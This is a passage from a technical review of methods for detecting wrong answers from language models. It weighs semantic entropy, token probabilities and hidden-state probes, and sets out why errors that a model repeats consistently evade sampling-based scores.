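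The labeled examples used for rescaling must include enough errors to estimate how the chance of error changes with the score. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the 50 examples that Wang and Zhang set aside would contain two or three errors on average, which is too few.

A threshold chosen on one set of questions may work on another. The CVS Health researchers chose thresholds for Llama 4 on biographies and applied them to science and geography, and vice versa. For claims, the F1 score fell by at most 0.028. This small drop is limited evidence that thresholds transfer, because about 73% of the science and geography claims were correct. With correct claims as the positive class, accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, and the tuned thresholds reached only 0.84. Thresholds did not transfer reliably between scores. For sentences in biographies, a threshold chosen for a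 cosine score cut the F1 of an entailment score from 0.60 to 0.31.

### Ranking and usefulness

These benchmarks measure how well a score ranks a model's answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The ranking's usefulness depends on how often the model is wrong, which can vary without changing the AUROC. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. With 25 errors in 500 answers, it flags 15 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 14% of the flagged answers are errors. With 370 errors in 500, roughly the number Qwen3-4B makes on HotpotQA, it flags 222 wrong answers and 26 right ones, so 90% of the flagged answers are errors.

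Measuring the accuracy of the answers that remain after filtering is closer to how the scores are used in practice. Bouchard and Chauhan found that Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered 28% of open questions taken from Google searches. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 on the best text-only sampling score, 63% were correct. Whether filtering helps users also depends on how many answers it removes and what users do when they get no answer. They may search elsewhere or guess, and a benchmark with a fixed list of questions doesn't record either.

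## Errors that sampling misses, and disagreement that is not error

Suppose a model wrongly answers 1887 whenever it is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened. If five sampled answers are identical strings, any NLI classifier that predicts that a text entails itself puts them in one cluster, and the semantic entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0. An encoder gives identical texts identical vectors, so every embedding distance is also 0. If the five answers word the date differently, a good classifier still puts them in one cluster and a good encoder still places them close together.

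A better comparison method or formula can't fix this. In the earlier notation U = F(S), five identical answers of "1887" produce the same table of comparisons S as five identical answers of "1889", so every formula F gives both sets the same score.

A consistent error therefore can't have higher entropy than a right answer and can at best tie with it. If 90% of right answers also have an entropy of 0, a consistent error ties with those and ranks below the other 10%, for an AUROC of 0.45. For errors repeated in every sample, semantic entropy computed from counts can't have an AUROC above 0.5.

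Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, confirmed this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated one answer at temperature 0 and 15 at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as consistent if all 16 entailed one another. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on all other errors. A few AUROCs on consistent errors exceeded 0.5, probably because they calculated entropy from ten samples and not from the 15 used to identify those errors.

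The developers of semantic entropy acknowledged from the start that it misses errors a model makes consistently. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*, Sebastian Farquhar, a co-author of the 2024 *Nature* study, said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that most current uncertainty methods are just clustering algorithms, which measure a model's consistency rather than its correctness.

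### How often models repeat an error

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, put questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages, to Llama 3 8B ten times each. For about 12% of the model's wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. That figure does not include any errors that the model repeated in different words.

The measured frequency also depends on the number of samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.9, the chance that every sample contains that answer is 59% with five samples, 35% with ten and 21% with 15. A system that draws five samples will therefore produce many more errors with zero entropy than Tan and colleagues would count under their strict definition.

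Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. An uncertainty score can therefore look worse as models improve. Suppose a score's AUROC is 0.45 on consistent errors and 0.90 on inconsistent ones. For a small model with 50 consistent and 350 inconsistent errors, the overall AUROC is 0.84. For a large model with 50 of each, it is 0.68, although the AUROC on each kind of error is unchanged. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

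### Why models repeat errors

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training lead a model to make the same mistake in every sample, but they didn't test either cause. The weak results of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers, are consistent with the first. A systematic fault in reasoning, one of the causes OATML lists, would have the same effect.

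Another possible cause is the training that follows pretraining, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training can concentrate probability on fewer answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Suppose a pretrained model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two others with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Five samples all repeat the wrong answer 8% of the time. If further training sharpens the distribution as much as halving the temperature would, without adding relevant information, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. All five samples then repeat the wrong answer 29% of the time, which makes the error much harder to detect.

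The evidence that this narrowing accounts for many missed errors is indirect and rather weak. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained further to counteract mode collapse. Uncertainty scores predicted errors only marginally better for those versions. Narrowing may matter little for factual errors, or the additional training may have restored variety mainly on questions with several good answers. A direct test would compare one model's answers to the same questions before and after instruction training.

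Narrowing can't be the only cause, because *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found confident errors in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, even when the model knew the answer.

### Knowledge and certainty

Simhi and colleagues sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty. To test the first, they ask trivia questions directly and conclude that the model lacks the fact if it consistently fails. For questions it consistently answers correctly, they look for equivalent prompts that make it answer wrongly.

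They checked this sorting by "steering" the models, which means adjusting hidden states to push the output toward correct answers. This should work only if the model has the relevant knowledge. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but less than 8% of the others.

Sampling measures only certainty, so it can reveal errors the model makes with low certainty but misses those it makes with high certainty, whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. The remedy, however, depends on that knowledge. If the model lacks a fact, it needs a source for it, but if it has the fact, a better prompt may be enough.

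### Rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tested whether the model could reach the right answer with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, at least one attempt was right for 62% of the errors. No attempt was right for the other 38%. The model never expressed doubt in 36% of the errors and did so at least once in the remaining 2%.

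Kim and colleagues call the 36% "confabulations". OATML uses the word for nearly the opposite, answers that change arbitrarily when the model is asked again. The two groups can also overlap, because a model's answer can change with every rewording and be wrong each time.

The 62% overstates how well rewording works, because one lucky guess is enough for a question to count. Among these questions, the median share of paraphrases that led to a right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. At a rate of 15%, five independent rewordings would include at least one right answer 56% of the time, but it would usually be outvoted. Rewording may therefore expose disagreement without showing which answer is right. In Wang and Zhang's tests, SPUQ, which rewords the question, did no better than the best scores that keep the wording fixed.

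Rewording the prompt probably helps least with the errors that ordinary sampling misses. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly were more consistent across prompts than other errors.

Telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues added this instruction, the share of errors where no attempt gave a right answer or expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%. But a single expression of doubt in any attempt removed an error from this group, and the test didn't measure how many right answers would be lost because of the instruction. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, some of which read hidden states, missed an average of 50% of the errors that remained.

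### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues tried to make errors less repetitive by changing the model itself. Their first method trains the model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. Their second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The preferred output lists varied wordings of the correct answer, and the rejected one lists near-copies.

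Both methods train the model to vary only the wording of its answers. But Li and colleagues found that the meaning also varied more after training, especially when the model was wrong. A plausible reason is that a model can keep a fact fixed while changing the words if it knows the fact, but not if it is guessing.

They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three question sets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.712 to 0.761 when they used both methods. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one wording per answer, reached 0.736, so about half the gain didn't depend on varied wording. They also set a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers and measured the share of errors it accepted too. After training on varied wordings, this share fell from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD and from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

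The first method reduced accuracy on trivia questions, for example from 69.3% to 60.8% for Llama. This makes its AUROC harder to interpret, because a model that replaces uncertain correct answers with varied wrong ones gains errors that are easy to detect. DPO alone avoided this problem, leaving Llama's accuracy practically unchanged at 69.5% while raising its AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816.

Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy. It also leaves many errors undetected. Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy still gave misleadingly high scores to questions with several right answers.

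### Comparing with a second model

A second model may not share the first model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. On the rest, comparing the two models' answers could reveal an error that sampling from Qwen alone would miss.

Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the first model is consistently right on 800 questions and consistently wrong on 50, and the second repeats 5 of those 50 errors. Comparing their answers flags the other 45. If the second model also gets 10% of the 800 wrong, the comparison flags 80 right answers too, and only 36% of the flagged answers are errors. With a weaker second model, more right answers would be flagged.

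Tan and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind need 10 to 20 additional answers per question. In their alternative, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't generate an answer of its own. A probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples, then uses the second model's hidden states to predict whether the first model's answer is wrong.

A probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own hidden states. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.879. The Llama probe needs only Qwen's text, so the method could also check a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible. Even probes on models with 3 billion parameters, smaller than the model being checked, reached 0.81. This suggests that the probes may partly learn which kinds of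 question tend to get wrong answers.

### When right answers disagree

The opposite fault, disagreement without error, occurs when a question has several right answers, like the earlier request to name a French city.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov and Panov, 2026) measured this with 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. For example, it might name three European soccer tournaments and ask which club was the first to win them all. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because it omits a necessary detail, such as by asking about "those tournaments" without naming them. For the third question, only asking for clarification or refusing to answer counts as correct.

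The table shows text-only scores averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are prediction rejection ratios (PRR), which measure how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers. PRR is 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
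|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Number of clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

When questions had several right answers, the uncertainty scores of correct responses rose and overlapped more with those of errors. The effect varied widely between models. The PRR of the eigenvalue score fell from 0.786 to 0.305 for Llama 3.3 70B, but rose from 0.433 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-14B. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may know only one right answer and repeat it, while a larger model knows several and gives different ones. If so, the problem could get worse as models learn more.

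Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. Models usually picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so these answers looked less uncertain than ordinary errors. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, though the instruction to provide only the answer probably discouraged this. In a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, adding the other two kinds of question also made text-only scores worse.

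### Two kinds of uncertainty in one distribution

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why a score based on samples can't separate missing knowledge from a question with many answers. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

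The aleatoric uncertainty is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution of answers p*. The epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* log(p*/p), which measures how far the model's distribution p is from p*.

One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. The right answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, with estimated true probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has an entropy of 1.10 but an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.004. If a model instead divides its answers equally among 1889 and two other years when asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, its entropy is again 1.10. But only 1889 is right, so its epistemic uncertainty is −log(1/3), which is also 1.10.

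Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem affects every score computed from p alone. For any p over K answers, the true distribution could equal p, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the only right answer could also be the one the model considers least likely. Since p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, the epistemic uncertainty would be at least log K. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of p but doesn't show which case applies.

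If a question is known to have exactly one right answer, disagreement is much more informative. High entropy then means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the model must lack knowledge. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model has that knowledge, because it may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues can only limit how often this happens, using the model's average loss (the average of −log p for the right answer). If the loss is 0.5 and the model puts at least 99% of its probability on one answer for 80% of questions, their bound allows up to 14% of those confident answers to be wrong. This answers part of the criticism in *Position*. Consistency is evidence of correctness when a model is accurate on average, but it can't show which consistent answers are wrong.

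Tomov and colleagues define missing knowledge more strictly than most users need. They estimate p* from how often facts occur together in text. A model that always answers "heat" gives fuel and oxygen a probability of zero, so its epistemic uncertainty is infinite even though its answer is always right. They report that existing methods perform almost at random on questions with several answers. Goloburda and colleagues, who checked only whether each answer was right, found a smaller decline in performance. The eigenvalue score had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.81 on such questions, depending on the model.

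### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Since one distribution isn't enough, some methods collect several. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate multiple clarifications of a question and measure how the answers change. The total entropy of the answers then has two parts:

H(answer) = average H(answer | clarification) + I(answer; clarification),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the clarification.

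The question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia. Suppose a system writes one clarified version for each meaning and samples five answers to each. If all five answers to the first are "anagram" and all five to the second are "dyslexia", the entropy across all ten answers is 0.69 nats, but the entropy within each version is 0. All the disagreement then comes from the question's ambiguity, and the system could ask the user what they meant. If both versions instead produced the same mix of answers, the ambiguity would explain none of the disagreement.

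This doesn't help with the fire triangle question, which is already clear but still has several right answers. Comparing several models can fail there too. Tomov and colleagues point out that if each model always gives the same right answer, but a different one from every other model, the models disagree as much as possible even though none is wrong.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous, along with two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. They weighted the error predictors by the predicted probability of ambiguity. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions. It rose from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous, though not by design.

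The classifier's predictions, however, worked better than the actual ambiguity labels, which raised the PRR on TriviaQA only to 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier, which uses uncertainty scores as inputs, may also detect signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. When the error predictors already had all six of the study's uncertainty scores, the same method raised the PRR on TriviaQA only from 0.787 to 0.795. The approach also needs training questions labeled for ambiguity, which many fields don't have.

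## What token probabilities and hidden states add

Output-only scores can't distinguish an error from a correct answer if the model repeats both equally consistently. Token probabilities and hidden states may differ between the two, so scores that use them can distinguish some of these cases, but they require more access to the model.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score of this kind is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which takes only one answer to compute. For short answers, it can be as informative as many samples. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer to one question with probability 0.99 and to another with probability 0.80. Five samples all repeat that answer 95% of the time for the first question and 33% of the time for the second, so they often fail to distinguish the two. A few hundred samples would reveal the difference, but token probabilities measure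 it precisely with much less computation. Neither approach exposes an error to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99.

CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines token confidence with consistency. It multiplies an uncertainty score from token probabilities by the average disagreement between the displayed answer and the samples:

CoCoA = u(y) × (1/m) Σ [1 − s(y, y(j))].

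Here u(y) might be the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the displayed answer y, and s is a similarity between 0 and 1. In the Eiffel Tower example, two of the five samples disagree with the displayed answer, 1889, so the second factor is 0.4. The score is 0.08 if u(y) is 0.2 and 0.20 if u(y) is 0.5, so two questions with the same split among their samples can get different scores.

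A drawback of multiplication is that when every sample matches the displayed answer perfectly, the second factor is 0 and so is the score, however low the token probabilities are. If the similarity model rates paraphrases at 0.95, the second factor is 0.05, and the token probabilities can still rank the questions. But if it rates identical short answers at exactly 1, all questions with such answers tie at 0.

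Semantic entropy has the same problem even in its probability-weighted version, because dividing by the total always gives a single cluster a probability of 1. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, propose a score that skips this division. It uses the raw scores, or logits, that the model computes before turning them into probabilities:

E(k) = −(1/n) Σ z(i),

where the sum runs over the answers in cluster k, z(i) is the average raw score of the tokens in answer i, and n is the total number of samples. Lower energy means lower uncertainty.

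Suppose all five samples agree on each of two questions, with an average raw score of 25 on the first and 18 on the second. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, but their energies are −25 and −18, so the second answer counts as more uncertain. Energy also depends on cluster size. If only three of the five samples agreed on the first question, their cluster's energy would be −(3 × 25)/5 = −15.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, semantic energy raised the AUROC by 0.028 to 0.059, for example from 0.751 to 0.810 for ERNIE on TriviaQA. On questions where all samples fell into one cluster, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while semantic energy reached between 0.59 and 0.67. This signal is weak but could still be useful on Chinese SimpleQA, where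 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong.

This signal may not require raw scores. The average log-probability of an answer also varies among questions whose sampled answers all agree, but Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy. Their results show that ignoring the model's confidence when all the answers fall into one cluster loses information. They don't show whether ordinary token probabilities would recover as much of that information as raw scores do.

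Raw scores also have a theoretical problem, because the usual training objective doesn't fix their overall level. The objective depends only on the probabilities, and adding 10 to every token's raw score leaves those unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores are not strictly energies, and attribute their energy-like behavior to side effects of how developers initialize and regularize a network. Converting scores to probabilities removes the overall level, so users can't compute semantic energy from the log-probabilities a provider returns.

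### Spread among hidden states

A model computes a hidden state for each token at each layer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector. EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how far these vectors differ between sampled answers. It takes one vector per answer from a middle layer, computes the covariance matrix Σ of the K answers, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

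EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI),

where α is a small constant. The formula closely resembles semantic volume, but the vectors come from the model itself and not from a separate encoder. The model's own vectors might reflect differences that an encoder misses, such as the difference between 1887 and 1889.

EigenScore uses the model's hidden states, but it still measures consistency between sampled answers. If the samples are identical word for word, the score is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A model's hidden states depend only on the text it has processed so far, so identical answers to the same question have identical hidden states. Their covariance is zero, and the score takes its minimum value.

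Hidden states can also vary within a single answer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how widely each token's vectors spread across the layers, in both volume and direction. They add the entropy of the next-token distribution and train a small network on the resulting sequences, using answers labeled right or wrong. In one example, the answer wrongly places Praia in Portugal, and the spread rises sharply at the word "Portugal", which an average over all the tokens would obscure.

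On TriviaQA, their method had an AUROC of 0.893 with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it reached only 0.509 with the same model. Because the method learns from labeled answers, its lead over semantic entropy may come partly from the labels, not just the hidden states.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

A probe can also estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each training question once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and saved a hidden state. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They chose a threshold to split the entropies into high and low groups, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. In use, the probe takes the hidden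 state of one answer and returns the probability that its question has high semantic entropy.

Training the probes requires repeated sampling but no reference answers, so it could use any suitable set of questions. The probes predicted the high or low group with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could decide whether to answer before generating any text.

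A high AUROC for this task doesn't always mean that the probe detects the model's uncertainty. One of the datasets, BioASQ, has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because there are few possible answers. A probe could score well by detecting this type of question. A second experiment by Kossen and colleagues gives better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. They added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

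Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Both found errors about equally well on datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training, the average AUROC of the entropy probes was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and answer length. A plausible reason is that a correctness probe learns which subjects the model handles badly in the training data, and this doesn't carry over to new data. The entropy probes still did worse on new datasets than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

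A perfect entropy probe would also reproduce semantic entropy's failures, since training teaches it to predict low uncertainty for consistent errors.

### Probes trained on correctness

A probe trained on correctness may detect even consistent errors, because its training labels mark them as wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on TruthfulQA, using 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a question with a right or wrong answer from the dataset, took the hidden state at the last token, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was right. No question appeared in both training and test data.

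In one analysis, semantic entropy with five samples per question had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the probes. In a separate comparison on four models, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.60, while probes on each model's best layer had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.94. The entropy was usually low, averaging 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. When one answer in five differs in meaning from the rest, the entropy is 0.50, so in most sets all five answers must have had the same meaning.

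The comparison favors the probes because they classified answers that the researchers supplied, while semantic entropy depends on what the model writes itself. If the test includes both a right and a wrong answer to a question, an entropy computed from the question alone is the same for both. A probe that detects supplied falsehoods may also do worse on falsehoods the model produces itself, and Cho and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

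The advantage of hidden states over output signals also depends on the questions. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes". They compared this with a simple hidden-state rule, which checks whether the answer's vector is closer to the average vector for right answers or for wrong ones.

| Dataset | Probability of "Yes" | Hidden-state rule |
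|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Hidden states and token probabilities performed almost equally on the three ordinary datasets. They differed greatly only on TruthfulQA, probably because a model that has learned a misconception also rates it as true when asked. These tests didn't include semantic entropy on the ordinary datasets, so they don't show how hidden states compare with sampling there.

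Cho and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the information the probe finds. While Qwen2-7B generated answers, they added the probe's direction to its hidden states or subtracted it. The error rate ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, whereas random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The direction therefore influences what the model writes, but most of the errors remained.

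### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, questions and grading differ. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The 17 datasets included mathematics, summaries, code and tool calls. Sampling-based methods used five additional answers at temperature 1, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on hidden states to predict correctness.

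| Method | Signal | Questions | School mathematics | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Text, repeated | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Probability of "False" when asked | Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, repeated | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
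| EigenScore | Hidden states, repeated | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, labels | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

On questions, the log-probability of a single answer did slightly better than SelfCheckGPT, which needed five additional answers. SelfCheckGPT did better on summaries. EigenScore, which measures spread in the model's hidden states, did about as well as semantic entropy on questions. When the model was asked to judge its own answer, the probability it assigned to "False" worked much better than its stated confidence, but the prompts also differed, so access to token probabilities may not explain the whole gap.

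SAPLMA led on questions, but it was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on similar examples. This gave it an advantage over most of the other methods in the table, which need no such training. SAPLMA's lead was largest on tool calls, where its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for log-probability and 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT.

Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee good results. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC over all tasks was 0.661 for the text-only detectors, 0.665 for those using token probabilities and 0.659 for those using hidden states. Among the hidden-state methods, one reached 0.755, while another, which learns without correctness labels, reached 0.567.

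Some of these figures may overstate how well weak methods perform. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.5, although many are just above it. Scores with no predictive value should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so the direction of some scores may have been chosen to fit the labels. The semantic entropy probe also did better on questions than semantic entropy, the reverse of what Kossen and colleagues found on new datasets. Entropy from five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many examples can average out some of that noise.

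Srey and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods can change with the model and subject. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 and SAPLMA 0.779 with Llama 3.2 3B. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA had the higher AUROC, at 0.837 compared with 0.817. SAPLMA also had the higher AUROC on competition mathematics with both models.

### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

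A probe can have a high AUROC by itself and still add little to signals that are already available. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add. They trained one error predictor on many other signals and a second on those same signals plus hidden states, then compared the two on the same test questions.

The baseline combined five groups of signals: the identity of the answer, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, the prompt, and generation and sampling signals. The last group contained token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers. A logistic regression produced a score from each group, and another combined the scores. Hidden states supplied a sixth score.

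The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its catalog identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist in the catalog. The other task was multiple choice. The table shows AUROCs with and without hidden states, first for the full baseline and then for a baseline without generation and sampling signals.

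| Task and model | Full baseline | With hidden states | Gain | Reduced baseline | With hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.9853 | 0.9891 | 0.0038 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.9668 | 0.9725 | 0.0057 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.5684 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.5595 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |

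Adding hidden states to the full baseline raised AUROC much less on recall than on multiple choice, but recall also left much less room for improvement. For Qwen on recall, even a perfect predictor would have raised AUROC by only 0.0111. The two tasks differ far less when gains are measured as a share of the remaining distance to an AUROC of 1. Hidden states closed 14% of that distance for both models on recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

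The recall baseline was so strong because whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, and the same ones recurred in training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.9826. The task also counted an answer as correct if its identifier existed but belonged to a different weakness, so it measured the detection of invented identifiers, not of wrong answers in general. When Li, Ma and Wang divided the catalog into blocks and used a different block for each test, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.81 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.029.

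On multiple choice, the baseline without generation and sampling signals was only slightly better than guessing, so hidden states supplied nearly all the predictive power. Adding them raised Qwen's AUROC by 0.257, but the gain was this large because the reduced baseline was weak. The combined AUROC was 0.825, lower than the 0.849 reached when hidden states were added to the full baseline.

The full baseline includes token probabilities, which users of a text-only model can't see, and the reduced one omits agreement among samples, which they can compute. The value of hidden states over a good output-only score is therefore probably between the gains over these two baselines, but Li, Ma and Wang didn't test this directly.

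The gain from hidden states also depends on how much of the response the baseline uses. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's responses usually contained an explanation and had a median length of 886 characters, while Qwen's were usually just a letter. The original baseline included the chosen option but not the explanation. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, while Qwen's hardly changed.

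The text of a single long answer can help predict whether it is correct, even without repeated sampling. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as they reasoned through hard mathematics problems. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Combining the probe with the text features improved the result further, so the hidden states added information beyond those features, but much less than the probe's own AUROC might suggest.

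The probe also missed many errors that another attempt might have avoided. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the larger model's reasoning from several points and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. In some wrong attempts, the model could still succeed before a particular step but almost never did after it. The probe gave 81% of these attempts at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the wrong attempts that remained recoverable throughout. Sampling several complete solutions might expose some of these errors, because the model can solve the problem on another try, but the experiment didn't compare the probe with a disagreement score.

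### Probes under changed conditions

Probes learn from particular examples, so they may fail when the task changes. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and claim checking. The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2-7B, it rose from 0.66 to 0.91.

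On HaluEval, a dataset with a different format, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, meaning they tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. The hidden states thus contained a useful signal, but in a different direction from the one the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

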